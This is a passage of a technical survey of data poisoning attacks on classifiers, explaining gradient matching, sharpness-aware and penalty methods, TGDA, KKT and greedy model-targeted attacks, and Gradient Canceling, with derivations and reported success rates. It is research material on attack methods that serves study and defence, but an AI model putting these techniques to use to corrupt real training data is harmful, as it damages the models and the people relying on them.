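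This objective is closely related to the hypergradient $-M^\top H^{-1}\nabla F(w)$. If the attacker maximised the plain dot product of the two gradients, each update would move the data along $M^\top\nabla F(w)$, up to a constant. A step against the hypergradient gives the same update if the identity matrix replaces $H$. Gradient matching is therefore similar to implicit differentiation with the identity as a crude approximation to the inverse Hessian, computed at a model that the attacker never retrains.

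### When alignment lowers the attacker's loss

Suppose the victim takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the training loss $L$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\nabla F$ and $\nabla L$. If $\nabla F$ changes by at most $C$ for each unit of distance that the parameters move, then

$$F(w - \eta\nabla L) \;\le\; F(w) - \eta\,\|\nabla F\|\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\theta + \frac{C\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

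The attacker's loss is therefore certain to fall if the cosine is positive and the step is small enough:

$$\eta < \frac{2\cos\theta}{C}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla F\|}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

Geiping and colleagues give a similar condition, but with the ratio of the two gradients inverted, which must be a slip. For example, if $F = w^2/2$, $w = 1$ and the training gradient is 10, their version would allow a step of $\eta = 1$, which moves $w$ to $-9$ and raises $F$ from 0.5 to 40.5.

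They also conclude that if the cosine stays above some positive value throughout the later part of training, the victim's parameters approach a stationary point of the attacker's loss. This would not guarantee success, because the loss at that point can still be too high for the label to change.

A more serious gap is that the condition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, while the attacker controls only the poisons' part of it. In the three-point regression with $y = -2$, the attacker wants a slope of zero, and the poison's gradient, $w + 2$, is aligned with the attacker's gradient at every positive slope. Training still stops at $w = 0.5$, where the poison's gradient of 2.5 cancels the two clean points' combined gradient of $-2.5$. The search objective contains no term for the clean points' gradient.

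Large networks are usually easier to poison because they have enough parameters to fit both the clean images and the poisons. As a network fits the clean images, their gradients shrink, so the poisons can influence training even if they make up a small share of the data.

The theory also requires alignment at all the parameters the victim passes through, while the search measures it at only one setting. Geiping and colleagues checked this by tracking the cosine as they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. With clean data, the cosine was positive early in training and then turned negative, but with poisons it stayed positive throughout. This supports the proposed mechanism, although it doesn't guarantee the same outcome for another target or network.

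### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The search runs as follows:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one.
2. Choose images from the class that the attacker wants the target to receive, and add random changes within the budget.
3. Randomly shift, crop or flip each poison, as the victim's data augmentation would.
4. Compute the cosine objective, adjust the original pixels to reduce it, and project them back into the budget.
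5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Run the search eight times from different random changes and keep the best-aligned poisons.

Step 3 is differentiable because each pixel of a shifted image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. The attacker can therefore compute gradients through the shift and find changes that still work after the image is shifted.

Using data augmentation in the search made a large difference on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images, 1% of the training set, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 255-point scale. They attacked ten targets and trained eight victim models from scratch for each. Without augmentation in the search, the attack succeeded every time against victims that didn't augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against those that did. Adding augmentation to the search raised the success rate against victims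 that augmented their data to 91.25%. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%.

Gradient matching also uses much less computation than MetaPoison, because each update needs only the poisons' gradients and the surrogate never changes. The attack could therefore be run on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, using publicly available networks. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 trained from scratch when it could alter 0.05% of the images, changing each colour value by at most 8.

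The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google Cloud AutoML, with a budget of 0.1% and a much larger maximum change of 32. They ran the attack on one target five times. The attacker's label was among the model's top five answers in every run but came first in only one.

Poisons computed on one architecture can fail on another. At a maximum change of 8, poisons computed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against new ResNet-18 models but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older kind of image network. Using six surrogates, including two VGG11 models, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

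The 2020 success rates may also depend on how long the victim trains. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, measured a 72.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with the same 1% budget and maximum change of 16. They attribute the lower figure to training their victims for 160 epochs, whereas the original experiments used 40.

### Removing the second derivatives

Gradient matching avoids the inverse Hessian but still differentiates a training gradient with respect to pixels. Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, replace this second derivative with a difference between two ordinary gradients. They move the surrogate a short way in the direction the attacker wants, from $w$ to $w - \alpha\nabla F(w)$, and compute how the poisons' loss depends on their pixels before and after the move. The attacker changes the pixels in the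 direction

$$-\Big[\nabla_x\ell\big(w - \alpha\nabla F(w);\, x, y\big) - \nabla_x\ell(w;\, x, y)\Big].$$

For small $\alpha$, this direction is approximately $\alpha$ times the derivative of the dot product between the poison's gradient and the attacker's gradient. The method is therefore nearly equivalent to gradient matching without the cosine's normalisation. It is somewhat less accurate because a large $\alpha$ distorts the derivative.

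Zheng and Li report an overall success rate of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the architecture and above 80% otherwise. On large networks, the attack took half as much time as MetaPoison. It also works when the poisons come from a class other than the one the attacker wants the target classified as, whereas feature collision depends on the poisons having that label.

### Planning for a different training run

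A poison that works on the surrogate may fail on the victim because retraining ends at different parameters. He and colleagues tried to make the attack work across a neighbourhood of models:

$$\min_{z\in Z}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\; F(w(z) + v).$$

Here $v$ is a small change to the trained parameters, and $\rho$ limits its length. Suppose one edit gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 at the surrogate but 3 at the worst nearby model, while another gives 0.5 and 0.8. An ordinary search selects the first edit, but a search using the new objective selects the second because its effect is more stable. The name comes from "sharpness", a term for how quickly a loss rises around a trained model.

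Finding the exact worst change would require another search, so He and colleagues approximate it with one gradient step, $\hat v = \rho\,\nabla F(w)/\|\nabla F(w)\|$. They then match the poisons' gradient to $\nabla F(w + \hat v)$ instead of $\nabla F(w)$, which adds little computation. But the surrogate in gradient matching is trained on clean data and stays fixed, so $\hat v$ doesn't depend on the poisons. Their search therefore changes the direction the poisons have to match, but it doesn't measure how sharp the attacker's loss is around a poisoned model.

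The change still helped in the experiments. The table shows success rates against ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a 1% budget.

| Dataset | Maximum change per colour value | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 62.1% | 86.8% |

Most of these figures have reported standard errors of about three to four percentage points. The first gain is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gain on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, is much more convincing because it is nearly five times its standard error.

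The same adjustment improved a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching. With 1% of CIFAR-10 as poisons and a maximum change of 8, its success rate rose from 31.5% to 49.3%. Success still depends on the victim's architecture, even with the adjustment. When the victim used a pretrained vision transformer, a very different kind of image network, the targeted attack succeeded 41.5% of the time even with a maximum change of 16.

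### Giving the attacker and the learner the same loss

Indiscriminate attacks allow another shortcut. The attacker can try to raise the victim's training loss instead of its loss on new data:

$$\max_{z\in Z}\;\min_w\; L(w,z).$$

This problem is zero-sum because the attacker maximizes the same loss $L$ that the learner minimizes. At the inner optimum, $\nabla_w L$ is zero, so the indirect effect of the data $z$ through the parameters $w$ drops out of the derivative. The attacker only needs $\nabla_z L$, with the parameters held fixed.

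A zero-sum attack can fail because a high training loss need not mean poor performance on clean data. A flexible network can memorise the poisons. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu tried a zero-sum attack on MNIST with a 3% budget. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 percentage points, but a convolutional network became 0.42 points more accurate.

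In another version, the attacker and the learner both minimise the training loss. The image changes then become shortcuts, patterns that predict the label so well that the network doesn't need to learn what the images show. This is one way to make "unlearnable" images. He et al. report that changing every CIFAR-10 training image this way, by at most 8 per colour value, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.8% to 21.2%. Their sharpness-aware version lowered it to 10.9%, close to random guessing among ten classes.

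The method needs access to nearly the whole dataset. With 80% of the images altered, accuracy was 87.1% for the original method and 83.7% for the sharpness-aware version. With half altered, accuracy rose to 93.4% and 90.0%, because the clean half still gave the network enough to learn from.

### Turning the inner optimum into a penalty

Penalty methods keep the attacker's real objective and relax the requirement that training must finish. Mehra and Hamm let the search violate the stationarity condition $\nabla_w L = 0$ but charge it for doing so:

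$$\min_{z,w}\; F(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_w L(w,z)\|^2.$$

The search now treats the data and the parameters as variables in one problem. It takes several steps on $w$, then one on $z$, and gradually raises $\gamma$ so that violations are penalized more heavily.

This recovers the hypergradient without a linear system. For a fixed edit, the best $w$ satisfies $\nabla F + \gamma H\nabla_w L = 0$, so $\nabla_w L = -H^{-1}\nabla F/\gamma$ if $H$ has an inverse. The penalty's derivative with respect to the data is then

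$$\gamma M^\top\nabla_w L = -M^\top H^{-1}\nabla F,$$

which is exactly the implicit formula. In the three-point regression with $y = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the best $w$ is $36/37$, or about 0.973, and the derivative is 0.162. As $\gamma$ grows, they approach the true values of 1 and $1/6$.

Mehra and Hamm prove that, under further conditions, as $\gamma$ grows and the search solves each penalised problem more precisely, any point the search converges to satisfies the KKT conditions of a problem with the constraint $\nabla_w L = 0$. A convex learner satisfies this constraint only when training has finished. A neural network can also satisfy it at a saddle point or a maximum, where SGD would be unlikely to stop. Mehra and Hamm reduce this risk by adding the training loss to the objective at first and then phasing it out.

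If several models fit the training data equally well, the method follows the optimistic convention, which assumes that training produces the one that best serves the outer objective. This is useful when the same person controls both the outer objective and the training, as when cleaning a dataset, but a victim who trains normally has no reason to choose the model that suits the attacker best.

The evidence for deep networks comes mainly from such cooperative problems. Mehra and Hamm gave wrong labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10's training images and used the method to learn a weight for each image. The resulting network reached 79.7% accuracy, versus 71.6% for an alternative that solves the linear system approximately. Their poisoning test used one poison against a classifier with frozen features and kept a feature-collision term in the objective. The attack needed smaller image changes than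 the original feature-collision attack to reach the same success rate, but the test doesn't show how well the penalty works against a network trained from scratch.

### Updating the attacker and the learner alternately

The attacker can also avoid full retraining by updating the poisons while the learner is still training. Ordinary alternating gradient descent would fail because the attacker's score depends on the data only through the parameters, so the score's derivative with respect to the data is zero when the parameters are held fixed.

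Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) adds the missing indirect effect. Lu and colleagues used it for indiscriminate poisoning, where $F = -\ell_V$. Its updates are

$$z_{s+1} = z_s - \alpha\,D_zF(w_s,z_s), \qquad w_{s+1} = w_s - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_s,z_s),$$

with the total gradient

$$D_zF = \nabla_zF - M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_wF.$$

The first term is zero in data poisoning, so the total gradient has the same form as the implicit hypergradient, but TGDA evaluates it at a partly trained model. A conjugate gradient solver approximates the product with $H^{-1}$.

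The attacker can overshoot when the learner lags behind the data. In the three-point regression, an attacker with a step size of 18 moved the label steadily closer to $-5$ when the learner was fully retrained. If the learner instead takes one step of size 0.1 after each update, the slope after the first update is 0.7 rather than 0.5. The attacker reacts to this outdated slope and moves the label to $-4.1$, then past the goal to $-5.2$. Lu and colleagues gave the learner 20 steps for each attacker update, which brings it closer to a fully trained victim.

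They also used a neural network to generate the poisons from clean images and their labels. The attacker updates this network instead of the individual pixels, so the network can produce all the poisons together. The labels stay correct. The network is first trained to reproduce its inputs, but no fixed limit keeps each poison close to its original image.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for poisons equal to 3% of the training set. The victims trained from scratch.

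| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | Drop from label flipping | Drop from TGDA | TGDA search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 hours |

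The CIFAR-10 searches ran on eight graphics processors. On the MNIST convolutional network, Muñoz-González and colleagues' 2017 attack took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues also found that, with the poisons' share fixed at 3%, two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew. The same methods are therefore less effective on a full dataset than their earlier successes on a hundred or a thousand examples suggest.

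On MNIST, the more complex models lost less accuracy, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the simpler network.

These 2022 figures no longer represent the strongest known attacks. Engstrom and colleagues achieved a much larger drop of 14 points on CIFAR-10 in 2025, though their attacker also controlled the labels. In 2026, Liao and colleagues used KFAC to strengthen TGDA.

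### The methods compared

The search times in the table come from different experiments and hardware, so they indicate scale and do not rank the methods.

| Method | What the attacker differentiates | What stays fixed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | The poisons' features, with respect to their pixels | The feature extractors | No training during the search; 47 minutes for one version with 18 surrogates | The victim learns new features |
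| Gradient matching | The poisons' training gradient, with respect to their pixels | A trained surrogate | Second derivatives for the poisons only; under 4 hours for ImageNet | Clean data outweigh the poisons, or the victim's architecture differs |
| Sharpness-aware matching | The same gradient, matched to the attacker's gradient at shifted parameters | The surrogate and the shift | Slightly more than gradient matching | Retraining ends far from the surrogate |
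| Zero-sum attack | The training loss, with respect to the data | The learner, during each attacker update | No second derivatives; 63 hours for a convolutional network on MNIST | The network memorises the poisons |
| Penalty method | The attacker's loss plus the squared training gradient | Neither the data nor the parameters | Second-derivative products, but no linear system | The search ends at a model that normal training would not reach |
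| TGDA | The attacker's loss, through the inverse Hessian | The learner, during each attacker update | A linear system per update; 75 hours for a convolutional network on MNIST | The learner is far from an optimum, or the Hessian has no inverse |

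## What if the attacker chooses the corrupted model first?

Once a model-targeted attacker has chosen the parameters $w^\dagger$ that training should return, they can search for data without training a model, because computing a single gradient is enough to check whether a candidate dataset works.

In the three-point regression, the training gradient at slope $w$ is $6w - 5 - y$. An attacker who wants a flat line sets $w = 0$ and solves $-5 - y = 0$ to get the label $y = -5$ directly. The gradient search approached the same label by retraining the model repeatedly.

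Suppose the victim trains on a clean set $C$ and a set $P$ of poisons. If the loss is smooth and strictly convex, training returns $w^\dagger$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in C}\nabla_w\ell(w^\dagger; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j\in P}\nabla_w\ell(w^\dagger; x_j, y_j) = 0.$$

The first sum is a constant that the attacker computes once, and only the second contains unknowns. The nested problem is now a system of equations, one for each parameter. Mei and Zhu's attacks also aimed at chosen parameters, but they still solved the inner problem and took the implicit derivative at every step.

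The hard part is then choosing $w^\dagger$. The attacker wants a harmful model, but if $w^\dagger$ fits the clean data very badly, some other model will have a lower loss on the clean data and poisons combined, and training will return that model instead.

### Three attacks on a spam classifier

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, compared a direct attack on the bilevel problem with two attacks that start from chosen model parameters, which they call decoy parameters. They attacked two linear SVMs, one trained on 4,137 Enron emails to detect spam and the other trained on 25,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive from negative. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the clean data, and knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure.

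Before training, the victim also discarded the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. A filter like this accepts only inputs in a certain region, so the attacker can require every poison to lie inside it. Adding poisons to the data shifts the region slightly, but Koh and colleagues ignored this shift in most experiments and computed the region from clean data alone. With the region fixed, a filter changes only the set $Z$ of allowed edits in the bilevel problem.

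Koh and colleagues found decoy parameters by taking the test examples that the clean model fitted worst, flipping their labels, and training a model on the clean training set plus copies of these flipped examples. This model does badly on the test set. Its loss on the clean training data is usually only a little higher than the clean model's, because the flipped examples are few and the clean model already tended to predict their new labels. Different numbers of copies give different decoys, and the attacker tries them all.

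The three attacks approximate the bilevel problem in different ways:

- The influence attack uses no decoy. It follows the implicit hypergradient and projects each poison back into the allowed region, with a newly trained model in every round.
- The KKT attack picks a decoy and solves the gradient equation above for it, by minimising the squared length of the left-hand side.
- The min-max attack replaces the test loss with the training loss, which makes the problem zero-sum. It repeatedly adds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model.

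On its own, the min-max attack tends to pick points that no model could fit along with the clean data. These points raise the training loss, but the victim's model still classifies clean emails correctly. Koh and colleagues therefore required every poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy parameters. A point with a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the decoy pulls the model towards the decoy.

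The KKT attack is fast for an SVM because its equation is linear in the poisons' positions. The hinge loss of a point inside the margin has a gradient equal to the input, up to a sign set by the label. Koh and colleagues also proved that two distinct positions are enough, one for each class. In a two-class SVM or logistic regression, at most $n$ poisons at two positions can produce any parameters that $n$ poisons at arbitrary positions can, provided that the allowed region for each class is convex and fractional copies of a poison are permitted. The attacker then has to find only the two positions and the split of poisons between the classes. For each split, the SVM problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima.

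The clean spam classifier had an error of about 3%. With 3% poisons, the errors after filtering were:

| Attack | Error | Time to reach 17% error | Error when the attacker lacked the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 4.8 hours | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 19.0% |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor. It was too slow for the film reviews, where the decoy-based attacks raised the error from 12% to 29%. Judging by the last column, it also seems to have depended most on the particular test examples it was given. Decoy parameters depend on the test set only through the flipped examples used to create them.

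The decoy model doesn't have to be attainable. In some runs, Koh and colleagues did more damage by aiming for a very harmful decoy without reaching it than by reaching a milder one exactly.

Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters more heavily, often made the damage worse. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more tightly constrained model is less able to fit both the poisons and the clean points, so it fits the clean points less well. If the poisons had instead worked by making the SVM overfit, stronger regularisation should have reduced the damage.

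### Adding one poison at a time

The KKT attack needs the number of poisons in advance, and nothing guarantees that the model it produces will be close to $w^\dagger$. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed a greedy algorithm with such a guarantee for convex losses:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poisons chosen so far.
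2. Find the allowed example whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under $w^\dagger$ by the largest amount.
3. Add that example to the poisons.
4. Repeat until the largest gap falls below a tolerance or the budget runs out.

This brings training back into the loop, but each round trains a convex model once and needs no hypergradient.

A regression trained on the clean points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ has a slope of 1. The attacker wants a slope of zero and can add points at $x = 1$ with labels between $-5$ and $5$. The largest gap is at $-5$ when the slope is positive and at $5$ when it is negative. The first poison changes the slope to $1/7$, the second to $-1/2$, the third to $1/9$ and the fourth to $-2/5$. The slope keeps crossing zero in smaller swings, and after 100 poisons it is $-0.04$.

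Suya and colleagues measure the distance to the target by the largest remaining gap in loss on any allowed example. After $T$ poisons, their bound is

$$\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(w_T; x,y) - \ell(w^\dagger; x,y)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + L_C(w^\dagger) - L_C(w_C)}{\gamma\,T}.$$

Here $L_C$ is the total loss on the clean data, $w_C$ is the clean model and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the task and the target. The term $\alpha(T)$, from the theory of online learning, is the extra loss a learner accumulates by updating its model as examples arrive instead of knowing the best model from the start. With a convex loss, a strongly convex regulariser and a limit on how steep the loss can be, $\alpha(T)$ grows only as fast as $\log T$, so the distance shrinks to zero. The guarantee covers every attainable target, meaning any model that training on some set of allowed examples would return.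 The bound also shows why a target with a low loss on the clean data takes fewer poisons.

A second result gives a minimum number of poisons. Leave regularisation aside, and suppose that $n$ poisons make $w^\dagger$ the best fit to the whole training set. Any other model $w$ must then have at least as high a total loss. The poisons therefore have to make up for $w$'s advantage on the clean data, and each can contribute at most the largest gap in loss between $w$ and $w^\dagger$. This gives

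$$n \;\ge\; \frac{L_C(w^\dagger) - L_C(w)}{\max_{x,y}\left[\ell(w; x,y) - \ell(w^\dagger; x,y)\right]}.$$

The attacker can try any $w$ with a positive denominator and keep the largest answer. In the regression, the fraction equals $(6-3w)/(5+w/2)$ for positive slopes, which approaches 1.2 as $w$ approaches zero, so one poison is too few. Two poisons with the label $-3$ are enough, because they produce a slope of exactly zero. The greedy algorithm gets closer with every pair of poisons but never finds this solution, because it always picks an extreme label.

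In the experiments, the gap between the minimum and the number used varied by dataset. On Adult, a set of census records for predicting who has a high income, Suya and colleagues targeted three groups of low earners and tried to make the model classify every member as a high earner. In the other two tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and dogs from fish, they tried to raise the overall error. The table gives results for linear SVMs.

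| Data | Result | Poisons used | Share of clean data | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, three groups | At least 99.5% of the group misclassified | 1,866 to 2,163 | 12–14% | 1,667 to 1,863 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Error raised from 1.1% to 5.4% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Error raised from 1.1% to 14.1% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish | Error raised from 1.5% to 10.2% | 32 | 1.8% | 15 |
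| Dogs and fish | Error raised from 1.5% to 28.3% | 169 | 9.4% | 83 |

On the Adult dataset, the attack used at most 16% more poisons than the minimum, so no other method could have reached the same models with many fewer. But the minimum applies to one particular set of parameters, and a different model that makes the same mistakes might be reachable with fewer poisons.

For SVMs, the KKT attack did about as well as the greedy attack on the digit and dog-and-fish datasets. For logistic regression it did much worse, because the attack's equation is no longer linear in the poisons and the search for their positions is not convex. In one Adult group, with poisons equal to about 10% of the clean data, the model still classified 95.8% of the group correctly after the KKT attack, compared with 0.5% after the greedy attack.

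### Gradient Canceling

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the KKT attack to neural networks and asked which parameters poisoning can reach at all. Let $r$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Let $g_C$ be the average gradient of the clean examples at $w^\dagger$, and $g_P$ the average gradient of the poisons there. The gradient of the whole training set vanishes when

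$$g_C + r\,g_P = 0.$$

The poisons have to pull the parameters exactly as hard as the clean data, in the opposite direction. Gradient Canceling searches for such poisons by gradient descent on their inputs, with $w^\dagger$ and $g_C$ fixed:

$$\min_{P}\;\tfrac12\,\|g_C + r\,g_P\|^2.$$

Unlike gradient matching, this objective accounts for both the clean data's gradient and the size of the poisons' pull.

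### Which parameters can poisoning reach?

Lu and colleagues call $w^\dagger$ reachable at a ratio $r$ if some allowed set of poisons satisfies the cancelling equation. Whether $w^\dagger$ is reachable depends strongly on the loss.

In least-squares regression, a poison $(x, y)$ has the gradient $(w^\dagger\cdot x - y)\,x$. If inputs and labels have no limits, the attacker can point $x$ in any direction and choose $y$ to make the gradient as long as necessary. A single poison can then cancel any clean gradient, so any positive ratio is enough to reach any target, though smaller ratios require more extreme poisons. In the regression with three clean points, one poison at $x = 1$ must have the label $-6$ to flatten the line. If it counted for only a tenth of an example, the label would have to be $-60$.

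Logistic regression behaves differently because its loss limits how hard a poison can pull in one particular direction. With labels of $1$ and $-1$, write $\tilde x = yx$, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w\cdot\tilde x})$ and its gradient is

$$-\frac{\tilde x}{1 + e^{w\cdot\tilde x}}.$$

The inner product of this gradient with $w^\dagger$ is $-t/(1+e^t)$, where $t = w^\dagger\cdot\tilde x$. A positive $t$ means that the target model classifies the poison correctly. As $t$ grows, the numerator grows, but the gradient's factor of $1/(1+e^t)$ shrinks because the model fits the poison better. The fraction $t/(1+e^t)$ is largest at $t \approx 1.28$, where it equals about 0.28, so no poison can bring the inner product below about $-0.28$.

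The cancelling equation implies that $\langle w^\dagger, g_C\rangle + r\,\langle w^\dagger, g_P\rangle = 0$. Since the second inner product is at least $-0.28$, the attacker needs

$$r \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w^\dagger, g_C\rangle}{0.28}.$$

For example, if the inner product of the target parameters with the clean gradient is 0.014, the attacker needs at least 5% as many poisoned points as clean ones to reach the target, whatever algorithm they use and however extreme the points are.

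With unlimited inputs, this ratio is also sufficient. The attacker can put every poison at $\tilde x = a\,g_C$ for some number $a$. Every poison gradient then lies along the clean gradient, and the cancelling equation reduces to

$$\frac{r\,a}{1 + e^{a\langle w^\dagger,\, g_C\rangle}} = 1,$$

which has a solution exactly when $r \ge \tau$. If the inner product is negative, the threshold is zero and any positive ratio works, as in least squares. If it is positive, shrinking $w^\dagger$ slightly would lower the clean loss, and the poisons have to hold the parameters at their full size against that pull.

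Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on 200 two-dimensional points that logistic regression classifies perfectly. They chose targets that misclassify every point, and Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy to zero when the ratio reached each target's threshold.

The threshold limits the attacker's choice of parameters more than it limits the harm. Multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by the same positive number changes its confidence but none of its predictions. Lu and colleagues give an example with three training points in which clean training returns parameters $w_C$. Reaching $2w_C$ would require poisons equal to 67% of the clean data, reaching $w_C$ requires none, and reaching $\tfrac12 w_C$ requires any positive amount, yet all three models make the same predictions. An attacker who cares only about predictions can therefore aim for a less confident version of a harmful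 model. On MNIST, halving the target parameters of a logistic regression cut the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. At a poison ratio of 3%, the attack then lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points instead of 23.

For more than two classes, a similar argument replaces 0.28 with a larger constant, about 1.1 for ten classes, which lowers the threshold. For neural networks, the argument applies to the last layer, whose inputs are the features the target network computes. In both cases, reaching the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient, because cancelling one inner product doesn't cancel the whole gradient.

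Model-targeted methods can also measure how hard a targeted attack is. To help defenders, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) estimates parameters that misclassify only one chosen test example, then uses them to gauge how difficult that example is to poison.

### Poisoning compared with direct corruption

One way to investigate why indiscriminate attacks on neural networks did so little damage for so long is to change the parameters directly instead of poisoning the data. Parameter corruption does this by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, with a limit on the length of the change relative to the length of the original parameters.

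Lu and colleagues compared it with TGDA, their earlier poisoning attack, on MNIST. At a poison ratio of 3%, TGDA changed the parameters of a logistic regression by 2.45 times their original length, those of a fully connected network by 0.55 and those of a convolutional network by 0.74. Accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. Changing the parameters directly by 0.5 times their original length lowered accuracy by roughly 23, 20 and 25 points, respectively. TGDA had moved the parameters far enough to cause serious harm, but mostly in directions that had little effect on accuracy.

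Part of this gap came from a weak search. Lu and colleagues used directly corrupted models as targets for Gradient Canceling, then retrained victim models from scratch on the clean data and the poisons. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Victim and data | Direct corruption | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% |
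|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | about 20 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | about 25 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

The rest of the gap depended on the budget. The thresholds that Lu and colleagues report for these targets range from 0.98 to 2.48, or 98 to 248 poisons per 100 clean examples. When the ratio matched the threshold, Gradient Canceling came within about two points of direct corruption on every model. But at a ratio of 3%, far below what is needed to reproduce the targets, it already caused more than half of the damage to both ResNets. As with the spam classifier, an attacker can do harm even without reaching the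 target parameters.

These thresholds are also less firm than the one for two-class logistic regression. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class constant because it predicted their results better, although the proven limits are about 4 times lower for ten classes and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet. One of their experiments suggests that the two-class figure isn't a true limit here. TGDA had produced a logistic regression on MNIST with as many poisons as clean examples, a ratio of 1, which is below that model's reported threshold of 2.33. When Gradient Canceling fails at a ratio between the proven limit and the reported threshold, an imperfect search could be the cause.

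A larger qualification is that poisons in the main experiments could contain pixel values outside the range of the clean data. Restricting them to that range reduced the damage at a poisoning ratio of 3% from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. This may help explain why Gradient Canceling did poorly under pixel limits in Engstrom and colleagues' 2025 comparison, where their own attack outperformed it. The attacker in these experiments also knew the victim's architecture and the clean training data.

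### What a zero gradient leaves open

As with the penalty method, a neural network's training loss can have a zero gradient at parameters that ordinary training would not reach.

A loss with one parameter is enough to show the problem. If the poisons turn the training loss into

$$L(w) = \tfrac14\,(w^2 - 1)^2,$$

its gradient is $w^3 - w$, which is zero at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. An attacker who aimed at $w^\dagger = 0$ has satisfied the cancelling equation, but zero is a local maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it after the slightest nudge. An attacker who aimed at $-1$ has chosen a true minimum. Gradient descent with small steps still ends at $1$ if it starts from any positive value.

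Lu and colleagues define reachability by the zero gradient alone but note that a stricter definition could also require suitable curvature or stability. Positive curvature in every direction would rule out the first failure but not the second, which depends on where the victim starts. Koh and colleagues raise the same concern about extending their attacks to neural networks, where poisons that work with one random seed may fail with another.

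The attack therefore has to be tested by retraining, and the accuracy drops in the table come from retrained networks. They show that training can produce a model roughly as harmful as the target when the budget is large. However, every attack in the comparison used the same random seed for the victim's starting parameters, so the results don't show how often training from a different start would produce a similar model. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that training reached the target parameters.

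### Learners with constraints

Some learners are trained under limits on their parameters or predictions. For example, a model that predicts the queue at a traffic light may have to respect the shortest and longest green times. The trained model then changes continuously with the data, but the direction of change can shift abruptly when a constraint starts or stops binding. The ordinary derivative doesn't exist at such a kink.

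Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, address this problem for intelligent transportation systems (ITS). They use the semi-derivative, which measures the rate of change when the data move from $z$ in one direction $d$:

$$Df(z)(d) = \lim_{t\to 0^+}\frac{f(z + t\,d) - f(z)}{t}.$$

Suppose the learner picks the smallest $w$ that satisfies $w \ge z$ and $w \ge -z$, so $w = |z|$. The attacker wants to raise $z + 2w$. This objective has no gradient at $z = 0$, but it rises at a rate of 3 if the attacker increases $z$ and at a rate of 1 if the attacker decreases $z$. The attacker can compare the two rates and increase $z$.

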